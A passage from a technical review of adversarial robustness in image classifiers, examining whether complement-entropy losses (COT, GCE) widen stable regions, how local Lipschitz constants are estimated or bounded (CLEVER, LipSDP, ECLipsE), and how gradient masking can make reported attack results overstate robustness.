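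| Unchanged | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.811 | 1.36 | 0.21 | −0.58 |
| Doubled | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.47 | 0.02 | −0.21 |

Halving the logits lowers the GCE loss, although the network becomes much less confident in the right answer and its margin shrinks. The incorrect classes look much flatter only because all the logits are closer together. A rise in complement entropy on test images is therefore not evidence of a wider stable region, and neither is a larger margin or a smaller Lipschitz constant on its own. Two networks have to be compared by the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

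### Rivals with different slopes

Even if training did not change any Lipschitz constant, equal probabilities for the incorrect classes would usually be the wrong target. The guaranteed radius is the smallest value, over the incorrect classes, of the margin divided by its Lipschitz constant. Equal probabilities give every incorrect class the same margin, regardless of how quickly that margin can shrink as the input changes.

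Suppose there are three classes, horse, dog and deer, and horse has a probability of 0.9. The Lipschitz constant is 4 for horse's lead over dog and 1 for its lead over deer, so the lead over dog can shrink four times as fast.

| Probability of dog | Probability of deer | Complement entropy | Dog margin ÷ 4 | Deer margin ÷ 1 | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 2.89 | 0.72 |
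| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 2.30 | 1.12 |
| 0.00014 | 0.09986 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The even split has the highest complement entropy and the smallest radius. The best split makes the quotients equal and triples the guarantee, yet its complement entropy is almost zero. More generally, for fixed constants Lⱼ and a fixed p, the radius is largest when each incorrect class has the probability

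pⱼ = p · exp(−r Lⱼ)

where r is the resulting radius, set so that the incorrect probabilities sum to 1 − p. This is an even split only if all the constants are equal. For a linear classifier the bound is exact, so the robust radius itself changes in this way, along with the guarantee.

These constants would change during real training, so the numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect, not its size. They also suggest another reading of the hierarchical objective, which lets classes similar to the true one keep more probability than dissimilar ones. If a network scores dogs and cats on many of the same features, a perturbation may move both logits together and change the gap between them only slowly. Extra probability for "cat" would then reduce robustness only slightly on a photograph of a dog. Nobody appears to have checked whether similar classes have smaller constants, although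 some later losses set a separate margin for each incorrect class.

### Whether clustered features lower the constant

The counterexamples show what is possible with a low loss, but training does not pick at random among all networks with a low loss, so there is still a reasonable defence of flattening. If GCE pulls the images of each class into a tight cluster in the network's last hidden layer, the network has become insensitive to many differences between images of the same class. Some small perturbations resemble those differences, so the network may be insensitive to them too. Training would then lower the local constant even though the loss has no term for it.

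Wei and colleagues develop a version of this idea into a training method. For each training image, they find its eight nearest neighbours and divide the distance to each by the sum of all eight distances. They do the same for the network's outputs and penalise differences between the two sets of values. They argue that the penalty would control L if training images were extremely dense around an input, but acknowledge that such density is an ideal that "can hardly be practical".

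Even in the ideal case, the penalty also does not bound L. Dividing by the sum removes the overall scale, so a network that stretches every distance a hundredfold has the same penalty as one that stretches none. The penalty can stop a network from being much steeper in some directions than in others, and this may well help, because a common scale factor cancels out of the quotient anyway. The input distances also come from a separately trained feature extractor, and two images that differ by only a few brightness steps can be far apart by that measure.

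The method improves robustness somewhat. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2 brightness steps, the added penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, from 2.44% with ordinary training to 15.11%. Accuracy under PGD was 28.00% with near neighbours but 21.26% with randomly chosen images, so the local structure seems to matter. During ordinary training, the penalty term rose while cross-entropy fell, which suggests that fitting the labels distorts the neighbourhoods. However, these results are not evidence for GCE, because the penalty preserves differences between neighbouring images, including those of the same class, whereas a tight cluster erases them.

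Direct tests suggest that tight clusters don't protect against adversarial attacks. The researchers who first described neural collapse claimed that it helps, but the collapsed networks that Su and colleagues tested had zero accuracy under PGD. Attacks aimed at a wrong class chosen in advance also succeeded on every image and moved its features close to that class's direction. A small change in the pixels could therefore move features across the whole gap between clusters, so the map from pixels to features was very steep. Pushing the clusters further apart makes such a map steeper still, unless crossing the gap then requires a larger change in the pixels.

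Su and colleagues also found that, in earlier layers, perturbed images were about as tightly clustered as clean ones. A simple classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class centre in an early layer correctly classified about 40% of the adversarial examples that fooled the full network. This suggests that much of the steepness arises in later layers, close to where the clusters look cleanest. It doesn't prove that the early layers are robust, because the attacks did not target the simple classifier. The fourth premise also requires the benefit to hold on new images, but the clusters form mainly on training images, and the collapse did not carry over to the test set.

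### What the t-SNE plots can show

Chen and colleagues' evidence for a wider gap between classes is a set of t-SNE plots of CIFAR-10 features, in which the classes overlap less with GCE than with cross-entropy. t-SNE converts the distances between feature vectors into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that their neighbour probabilities there are similar. It adjusts the distance scale separately for each point, so the size of a gap on the plot does not measure the gap between the features.

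Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that adding the same number to every squared distance between distinct points leaves the possible t-SNE plots unchanged. Suppose points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 3. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes these to 10 and 10.39. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters and has a maximum of 1, drops from 0.67 to 0.04, but both datasets can produce the same plot. In general, any plot with well-separated clusters could come from data in which the clusters are barely separated.

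The plots still contain some information. This construction preserves the order of the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. Bergam and colleagues also cite earlier theorems guaranteeing that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters on the plot. Cleaner clusters with GCE are therefore reasonable evidence that an image's neighbours in feature space more often belong to its own class, which fits GCE's slightly lower error on clean images.

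A t-SNE plot of the features reveals very little about the Lipschitz constant. The constant compares changes in the output with changes in the pixels, and t-SNE uses no pixel distances when it plots features. Multiplying all the features by ten also leaves the plot unchanged. Chen and colleagues show cleaner clusters for adversarially trained networks with GCE too, but in those tests, replacing cross-entropy with GCE raised accuracy under PGD by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

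### The closest available measurements

No one appears to have published a measurement of the local Lipschitz constant of a network trained with COT or GCE. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) compares estimates of the constant across ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES and two methods that regularise the gradient or local linearity, but includes no entropy-based objective.

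The closest evidence is on label smoothing. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) estimated the L-infinity radius of the stable region by dividing the gap between the true logit and a rival's by the L1 norm of the difference between their gradients at the image. The estimate is not a guarantee, because it treats the network as linear around the image. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted that 55.0% of images would survive a one-step attack of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, and 56.2% did. On MNIST, where the allowed changes were much larger, it predicted 56.7% for an adversarially trained network, but 95.3% survived.

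On MNIST, label smoothing alone reduced the difference between the gradients, as the argument for flattening predicts. But it reduced the logit gap at least as much, and robustness dropped slightly. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) reaches a more favourable conclusion from the smaller gradients, but its condition for a successful attack has a 1 in the numerator instead of the gap between the classes, so smaller gradients always appear to help. The MNIST result confirms that a loss on the outputs can change the gradients without improving the quotient. It doesn't establish how GCE behaves, because label smoothing limits the margin and GCE does not.

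Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training, by contrast, shrank the logit gap but shrank the gradients far more, so the ratio of gap to gradient rose. The best-established defence therefore works by reducing the gradients, even though it also shrinks the logit gap, which is nearly the reverse of the argument for flattening.

They also found that label smoothing became much more effective when they added random noise to the training images, because the gradient difference dropped sharply. They argue that a regulariser affects the network only at the images it trains on, and that noise extends its effect to the surrounding inputs. If this is right, flattening only at the training images is a weak way to control the network around them, and flattening at noisy copies might do better. Noise still does not guarantee a small local Lipschitz constant, because random samples can easily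 miss a narrow steep direction.

Mean squared error offers another partial comparison. It trains a classifier to output 1 for the true class and 0 for every other, which levels the incorrect outputs but also fixes their scale. On a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* found slightly lower Lipschitz bounds with this loss than with cross-entropy, and attributed the difference to the restricted outputs. The target margin is only 1, so the lower bounds do not imply a larger radius.

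Penalising the slope directly has a clearer effect. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy to one trained with an additional penalty on its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For every size of ball tested, the penalised network had smaller upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant and failed less often under perturbation.

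## Estimating local Lipschitz constants, and how well they track robustness

The certified radius is the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that almost every network built from standard layers has a finite constant after training, but that its value is unknown. Researchers therefore use either an estimate or a proven upper bound. An upper bound can make the radius too small, but an estimate can also make it too large. For example, with a margin of 2 and a true constant of 4, the guaranteed radius is 0.5, but an estimate of 2.5 gives 0.8.

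### Estimating the constant from sampled gradients

The gradient norm at any point in the ball is at most the local constant, so the largest of many sampled norms approaches the constant from below. CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, tries to extrapolate from the samples to the maximum that they missed. For one image and one incorrect class, it has five steps:

1. Take the margin function g, the predicted class's logit minus the incorrect class's logit.
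2. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball of radius R = 5 around the image, compute the norm of g's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 batch maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. It gives the probability that a maximum is at most y as exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and as 1 from there on. The fitted a is the highest value the distribution allows, and it serves as the estimate of the constant.
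5. Divide the margin at the image by a, and cap the result at R.

This takes 512,000 gradients for each incorrect class. To cover every possible error, CLEVER repeats the procedure for each incorrect class and returns the smallest score.

In extreme value theory, if the maxima of larger and larger samples settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper end, and gradient norms on the ball also have a finite maximum. But the maxima of some bounded quantities follow the Gumbel family instead, so Weng and colleagues tested the fit. For nearly every image, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level. However, the test uses only the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a narrow steep region that no sample entered.

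Uniform sampling also misses the region closest to the image. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so half of the points drawn around a CIFAR-10 image are more than 4.998 away from it. The chance that a point falls within 2.5 is 2 to the power −3,072. The samples are therefore noisy pictures, with a typical pixel value changed by about 23 brightness steps, while attacks on these networks succeed at L2 distances of around 0.2.

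Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found for the same images and target classes. The table gives average L2 values with the runner-up class as the target.

| Network | Attack distortion | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, 7-layer convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| The same with defensive distillation | 1.542 | 1.330 |
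| The same with bounded ReLU units | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| The same with defensive distillation | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| The same with bounded ReLU units | 0.152 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 |

In eight rows the score is below the attack distortion but close to it, which is impressive for a method that runs no attack. In the other three rows the score exceeds the distortion. It must be wrong there for at least some images, because a successful attack at a given distance rules out any larger robust radius. For the one-hidden-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average score is more than twice the average distortion. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack's L2 distortion for 15% to 25% of images, depending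 on the target class, though usually by a small amount. For the other two ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images, and no L-infinity score on ImageNet exceeded the attack's distortion.

An older estimator, which uses slopes between pairs of random points instead of gradients, does far worse. On the 7-layer CIFAR-10 network, it gives an average radius of 2.195 for the runner-up class, more than ten times the distance at which the attack succeeds. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is typically about 1/55 of the gradient norm.

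### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be much larger. Take an ordinary, fragile network and put a staircase function in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

This rounds every pixel value up to the next of c levels. With c = 255, it hardly alters an ordinary image, whose pixel values already have about that many levels. But rounding makes the gradient zero everywhere except at the steps, and random samples land exactly on a step with probability zero. Every sampled gradient norm is therefore zero, and CLEVER treats the network as constant and extremely robust, although the network is about as fragile as before.

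CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then satisfies the theory's conditions, and narrowing the ramps makes sampling a non-zero gradient as unlikely as desired. For whole images the ramps must be very narrow, because every pixel value in every sample could land on one. With 512,000 samples of 3,072 values each, a 98% chance of missing every ramp requires ramps that fill about one part in 10¹¹ of each step. Such narrow ramps make the example contrived, but it still disproves any claim that the score is a lower bound for every Lipschitz function.

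Finite precision causes the same problem in less contrived cases. A computer rounds every number, so any function it computes is either constant or changes in small jumps. A sigmoid unit with a large input can have a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which has the same effect as a staircase. CLEVER does not flag this, so a user with a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

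### Differentiating around the staircase

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know what their network contains and can work around a staircase function. Their remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), applies the rounding as usual when computing the output but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient, because the rounded value h(x) is close to x. The gradient at a sample is then the original network's gradient at the rounded sample. They also noted that they always measure logits, which avoids saturation in the last layer, and that their samples spread widely enough to escape a small flat region around the image.

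They tested the remedy on a 121-layer DenseNet and 100 ImageNet images, using two input transformations: JPEG compression and a reduction in colour depth from 8 bits to 3. The table gives average L2 scores.

| Target class | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG compression | Carlini-Wagner distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
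| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, whereas without BPDA the rounding would have produced the highest possible score. BPDA therefore answers the objection when the user knows about the staircase. It does not help with the ramp version, which a computer can differentiate without an error message, or with gradients that vanish as a by-product of training and leave no separate layer to bypass.

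Even for a known staircase, the remedy measures a different function from the one in use. The bit-depth reduction sets the five lowest bits to zero, so an attacker who lowers a pixel from 32 to 31 changes the value the network receives from 32 to 0. The score does not account for this amplification and could overstate the radius. Weng and colleagues list only one attack distortion per target class for all three versions of the network, so the comparison can't show whether the scores for the transformed versions are low enough.

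Goodfellow's more general objection also holds, because good gradients at half a million points prove nothing about the points in between. Luo and colleagues likewise describe CLEVER as an estimate that provides no formal certificate.

### Logits or probabilities

Saturation matters for any measurement on a network trained with COT or GCE, because both losses push the probability p of the true class towards 1. Suppose there are only two classes and the logit margin starts at 10.2. Suppose also that the margin falls steadily by 146 per unit of L2 distance, the average rate Brau and colleagues found around one CIFAR-10 image. The gap between the two probabilities changes 2p(1 − p) times as fast as the margin.

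| Distance from the image | Logit margin | Slope of the margin | Gap between probabilities | Slope of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 146 | 0.9999 | 0.011 |
| 0.035 | 5.1 | 146 | 0.988 | 1.8 |
| 0.060 | 1.4 | 146 | 0.617 | 45 |
| 0.070 | 0 | 146 | 0 | 73 |

The probabilities look almost flat at the image itself, so dividing their gap by their slope there gives a radius of about 92, over a thousand times the true distance of 0.07. A valid Lipschitz constant for the gap must also cover the steep stretch near the boundary. That constant is 73, which gives a safe radius of 0.014. Using the logits instead of the probabilities gives the true distance of 0.07 exactly.

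The problem is worse in 32-bit arithmetic, where p rounds to 1 for very confident outputs and the computed slope is exactly zero. The gradient of cross-entropy also shrinks, by a factor of 1 − p. High confidence therefore normally produces small gradients of the probabilities or of the loss, and these would appear in a COT or GCE network even if its decision boundary had not moved.

### Proven upper bounds

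The simplest proven bound multiplies the largest stretching factors (the spectral norms) of the layers' weight matrices. It is loose because it assumes each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. If one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, together they change nothing. The true constant is then 1, but the product of the norms is 100. The overestimate also compounds with depth, so a factor of two per layer becomes a factor of about a million over 20 layers.

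LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, takes account of how the layers fit together. When the input to a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh unit changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so

v(u − v) ≥ 0

LipSDP scales this inequality by a non-negative multiplier for each hidden unit and adds the results. It then finds the smallest ρ for which the sum implies that the squared change in the output is at most ρ times the squared change in the input. This holds if a matrix built from the network's weights, the multipliers and ρ has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the smallest ρ that meets this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem whose global minimum a solver can find. The square root of that ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

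LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per hidden unit, while LipSDP-Layer has one per layer and needs less computation. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which applies the inequality to differences between pairs of units, but its proof contains an error. If the inputs of two ReLU units both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −2 to −1, their outputs rise by 1 and 0. The difference between the input changes is u = 0 and the difference between the output changes is v = 1, so v(u − v) = 1 × (0 − 1) = −1, which violates the inequality. The error doesn't affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, which apply the inequality only to single units.

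On small MNIST networks, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant than two earlier methods, and Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that these bounds nearly equal the true constants. They based this on how close the bounds were to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound on the true constant. However, a ReLU network's true constant can be smaller than this norm. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but multiplying its weights gives 2. LipSDP's bound can never be smaller than the norm, because its inequalities also allow units that pass their input on unchanged. The results therefore show that LipSDP-Neuron's bounds were close to the smallest that LipSDP can give, which may still be well above the true constant.

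LipSDP's running time rises quickly with network size. On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 units and 735 seconds with 3,000. For deep networks, LipSDP has to split the network into pieces and multiply their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the simple product. The bound is also global, so it has to cover inputs that look nothing like the image in question.

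In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani address both problems by solving one small program per layer and using the ball to limit the range of each unit's input. Suppose a ReLU unit's input is 3 at the image, and the layers before it can change this input by at most 5 per unit of distance. Within a ball of radius 0.5, the input stays between 0.5 and 5.5, so the unit is always on and its slope is exactly 1. Within a ball of radius 1, the input can range from −2 to 8, and the bound must allow for any slope between 0 and 1. Smaller balls therefore fix the slopes of more units and give tighter bounds. The method works through the network in order, using the bounds for earlier layers to find these ranges, and the computation it needs grows only linearly with depth.

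The gains are very large on random networks. For one with 30 layers and five inputs, the product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball, a lower bound on the true local constant, was 0.0015. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball, the bounds from their two more accurate variants fell almost to that value, so they nearly determined the constant. On a trained MNIST network, the gain was much smaller. The product of norms was 236, which guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.03 for a margin of 10, and the local bounds made the average certified radius 6.14 times as large.

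Exact methods also exist. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes a compromise that bounds the network's derivatives over the ball and, where the bounds are loose, splits the problem into cases. This comes close to the exact answer and can handle somewhat larger networks than exact methods can.

| Method | Result | Region | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Estimate, with no guarantee | Ball around the image | 512,000 gradients per image and class, feasible on ImageNet networks |
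| Product of layer norms | Upper bound, usually very loose | All inputs | Very low |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Upper bound, much tighter | All inputs | 12 minutes for 3,000 hidden units |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Upper bound, tightest for small balls | Ball around the image | Linear in depth |
| Mixed-integer programming | Exact constant for ReLU networks | Ball around the image | Feasible only for small networks |

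The tighter methods are hard to apply to the networks in the GCE experiments. ECLipsE-Gen-Local covers fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual ones to future work. LipSDP could treat a convolutional network as a very large fully connected one, but this would take much more computation. For a network like ResNet-56, CLEVER would be easy to run but would not give a certificate, and the product of norms would give one that is probably too small to be useful.

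### Constants and robust accuracy across training methods

If the constants track robustness in practice, even a rough estimate could help compare networks. The broadest evidence comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues trained networks in several ways and estimated the local constant by searching the L-infinity ball for large changes in the output. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with data augmentation and perturbations of up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness steps. TRADES penalizes how much an attack changes the output, and the number in brackets is the penalty's weight.

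| Training method | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % | Estimated constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.68 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 |
| TRADES (1) | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 |
| TRADES (3) | 85.55 | 46.63 | 22.42 |
| TRADES (6) | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 |

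The networks rank in almost the same order by constant as by robust accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Without data augmentation, the correlation drops to 0.64, and adversarial training has the smallest constant but is less robust than all three versions of TRADES. The constant therefore clearly separates ordinary training from robust training but is much less reliable for choosing between robust methods.

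A small local Lipschitz constant is not enough to make a network robust. Gradient regularisation and TRADES (1) have nearly equal constants, but TRADES (1) has twice the robust accuracy. Local linearity regularisation has about the same robust accuracy as gradient regularisation, although its constant is more than three times as large. Different margins may explain part of this, but the tables don't report them. Margins matter because halving every logit would halve both the margins and the constant without making the network any more robust.

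Some of the correlation also comes from the way the constant was measured. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it resembles computing robust accuracy, since both search for the direction in which the output changes most. If a network's gradients send the search in the wrong direction, the estimated constant will be too low and the measured robust accuracy too high, so the two measurements can agree even though both overstate the network's robustness.

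A correlation across training methods also cannot establish that reducing the constant causes robustness, because adversarial training changes the margins and the learned features too, and any of these changes could be responsible. Nor can we infer from the correlation that the images with the smallest constants are the most robust ones within a single network.

Yang and colleagues prove that high accuracy and a small Lipschitz constant are compatible. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Give each class a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and predict the class with the lowest score. At any image, the true class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. No score changes by more than 1/r per unit of distance, so no perturbation smaller than r can change the label. The closest CIFAR-10 training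 images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm, which would allow r = 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. But the theorem assumes access to every possible image of each class, so it shows that a robust classifier can exist but doesn't provide a way to train one.

Results from proven bounds agree with those from the estimates, but come from much smaller experiments. Fazlyab and colleagues found lower LipSDP bounds for robustly trained MNIST networks than for ordinary ones, although stronger robust training reduced accuracy along with the bound. In Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison, the network trained with a derivative penalty had smaller local bounds and a lower failure rate at every radius. However, they compared only one pair of MNIST networks, using L2 PGD attacks at eight radii and bounds computed at only 20 points. The penalty also acts directly on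 the derivatives that determine the constant. The fact that the bounds and failure rates both rise with the radius is not evidence that one tracks the other, because a larger ball cannot lower the true constant or the share of images that an attacker could make the network misclassify.

The relationship can even reverse when networks differ in size. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates the two conditions an image must meet to count toward robust accuracy. The network must classify it correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change the prediction. Perturbation stability is the paper's term for the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct. The table shows some of the paper's CIFAR-10 results for a 34-layer network trained with TRADES and attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

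| Width factor | Weight on the TRADES penalty | Clean accuracy, % | Perturbation stability, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |
| 1 | 21 | 68.95 | 75.17 | 46.26 |

With the penalty weight held at 6, wider networks generally had larger estimated constants and lower stability. But increasing the width from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by more than six points, because the gain in clean accuracy far outweighed the small loss of stability. Wu and colleagues estimated the constant as the largest gradient norm of the loss along ten attack steps, so their estimates can also reflect differences in confidence. Their theory is weaker than their conclusion, because it proves only that an upper bound on the gradient grows with the square root of the width,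 not that the gradient itself grows.

A larger penalty weight restored the wide network's stability and produced the highest robust accuracy in the table. The narrow network with a weight of 21 was the most stable but the least robust, because it misclassified nearly a third of the clean images. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero and perfect stability, but it labels only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

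## What attacks show, and how gradient masking misleads them

Without measured Lipschitz constants for networks trained with COT or GCE, the direct evidence that these objectives make networks robust comes from attacks. Chen and colleagues attacked their own networks, and the new objective did better than cross-entropy in nearly every test. But several results are hard to explain unless many of these attacks missed adversarial examples.

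### Single-step attacks on COT

Chen and colleagues tested COT mainly with FGSM, allowing it to change each pixel value by up to 0.1. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images misclassified.

| Network | Cross-entropy, FGSM | COT, FGSM | COT, FGSM transferred | COT, ten steps transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 62.23 | 52.72 | 54.96 | 84.36 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 65.60 | 56.17 | 59.39 | 83.77 |
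| ResNeXt-29 | 70.24 | 61.55 | 65.83 | 86.43 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 59.39 | 55.53 | 57.33 | 80.85 |
| DenseNet-BC-121 | 65.97 | 55.99 | 62.40 | 83.66 |

The perturbations in the two transfer columns come from the cross-entropy network, so the attacker never uses the COT network's gradients. A comparison of the first two columns shows that COT lowers the error by 4 to 10 percentage points.

However, the COT networks and the cross-entropy networks faced different attacks. The attacker used the gradient of cross-entropy on the cross-entropy networks, but on the COT networks added the gradient of the complement term to it and followed the sign of the sum. Chen and colleagues themselves conjectured that the complement gradient may "push away" the cross-entropy gradient, which might partly explain the result. FGSM uses only the sign at each pixel, so wherever the complement gradient is larger and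 has the opposite sign, the pixel moves in the direction that lowers cross-entropy.

This can easily happen on images that the network classifies confidently, because cross-entropy's gradient becomes small there while the complement gradient does not. The complement term does not act on the true class's logit, so the attack then barely reduces that class's score. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could leave the complement gradient out.

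The transfer results suggest that the summed gradient was a poor choice. On all five networks, perturbations made for a different network caused more errors than those made for the COT network itself. A white-box attacker can also train a second network and use its perturbations, so a competent white-box attack should cause at least as many errors as a transfer attack.

The ten-step attack used only transferred perturbations but still raised COT's error to 81% to 86%. The cross-entropy networks had errors of 82% to 88% under the same attack, so COT's advantage shrank to 0.8 to 3.6 points. Chen and colleagues didn't report a ten-step white-box attack on COT in that paper and left stronger attacks to future work.

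### Six attacks on GCE

In the GCE paper, Chen and colleagues tested more attacks, with the exponent set to 1/3. The table shows the percentage of test images still classified correctly under four L-infinity attacks, first with cross-entropy and then with GCE. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.04 is about 10 brightness steps and 0.2 is 51.

| Attack | Steps | CIFAR-10, 0.04 | CIFAR-10, 0.2 | MNIST, 0.2 | MNIST, 0.3 |
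|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 14.76 → 41.22 | 8.78 → 11.81 | 38.88 → 62.74 | 14.99 → 47.21 |
| BIM | 10 | 0.25 → 19.59 | 0.0 → 1.97 | 2.15 → 34.49 | 0.01 → 33.45 |
| MIM | 40 | 0.0 → 15.44 | 0.0 → 12.69 | 2.29 → 39.81 | 0.01 → 38.78 |
| PGD | 40 | 0.0 → 5.91 | 0.0 → 1.66 | 1.58 → 9.55 | 0.0 → 2.22 |

The saliency-map attack, altering at most 7% of the pixels, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 1.09% for the model trained with cross-entropy and 18.72% for the one trained with GCE. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy with GCE to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.6% on MNIST. With cross-entropy, accuracy fell to zero on both datasets.

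The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so the scores of 0.8% and 25.6% don't measure robustness at 0.04 or any other particular distance. An attacker without such a limit can turn any digit into any other, so the 25.6% is the share of digits for which the search failed. The paper does not give the average size of the successful perturbations, which would have been informative.

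Chen and colleagues re-tested COT in the same paper. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.04, COT's accuracy was 33.62% under FGSM, 7.49% under BIM and 0.0% under MIM, so COT is not robust to perturbations of this size.

It is less clear which loss the attacks on GCE maximised. The paper's formula for FGSM uses the gradient of "the training loss function", which for a GCE network would be GCE itself. GCE would be a very poor loss to attack, because it reaches its maximum, zero, whenever one wrong class holds all the remaining probability. If the network gives a picture of a horse 0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for "deer", the loss is already at its maximum, and changing the prediction to a wrong one cannot raise it. For adversarially trained networks, the paper says that PGD used cross-entropy. If the other tests did too, this objection disappears, but cross-entropy has other problems.

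### Attacks that should agree

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call BIM, MIM and PGD "extremely similar" and expect that when one of them fails, the others will usually fail too. The three attacks give nearly equal results on the cross-entropy networks, but their results differ by up to 37 points on the GCE networks.

Each attack result is an upper bound on the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so only the lowest result matters. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, MIM leaves 38.78% of the images correctly classified and PGD leaves 2.22%. PGD therefore found adversarial examples that MIM missed for at least 36.56% of the test images. On CIFAR-10 at 0.04, the corresponding figure is at least 9.53%. Both attacks took 40 steps, so the number of steps does not explain the difference.

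One remaining difference is that FGSM, BIM and MIM start at the image itself, while PGD starts at a random point in the ball. If the computed gradient at the image is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and the first three attacks never move the image, whatever the budget. GCE pushes the true class's probability p towards 1, and cross-entropy's gradient vanishes once 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. This would account for the MNIST results, where raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers accuracy by only about a point under BIM and MIM.

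Zero gradients at the starting image can't fully explain MIM's weaker result on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.2, BIM leaves only 1.97% accuracy while MIM leaves 12.69%. BIM also starts at the image, so few images can have a zero gradient there. MIM's running total of gradients may explain the gap, since it still includes the first gradients after the search has moved on, and those are the most likely to mislead. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation.

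The PGD result on CIFAR-10 may also be too high. At the same budget of 0.04, accuracy under PGD with GCE was 9.52% on Tiny ImageNet and 5.91% on CIFAR-10, although accuracy on clean images was only 61% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 93% on CIFAR-10. The Tiny ImageNet classifier should be easier to attack, because it is less accurate and its larger images have more pixels to change.

### Raising the loss without causing an error

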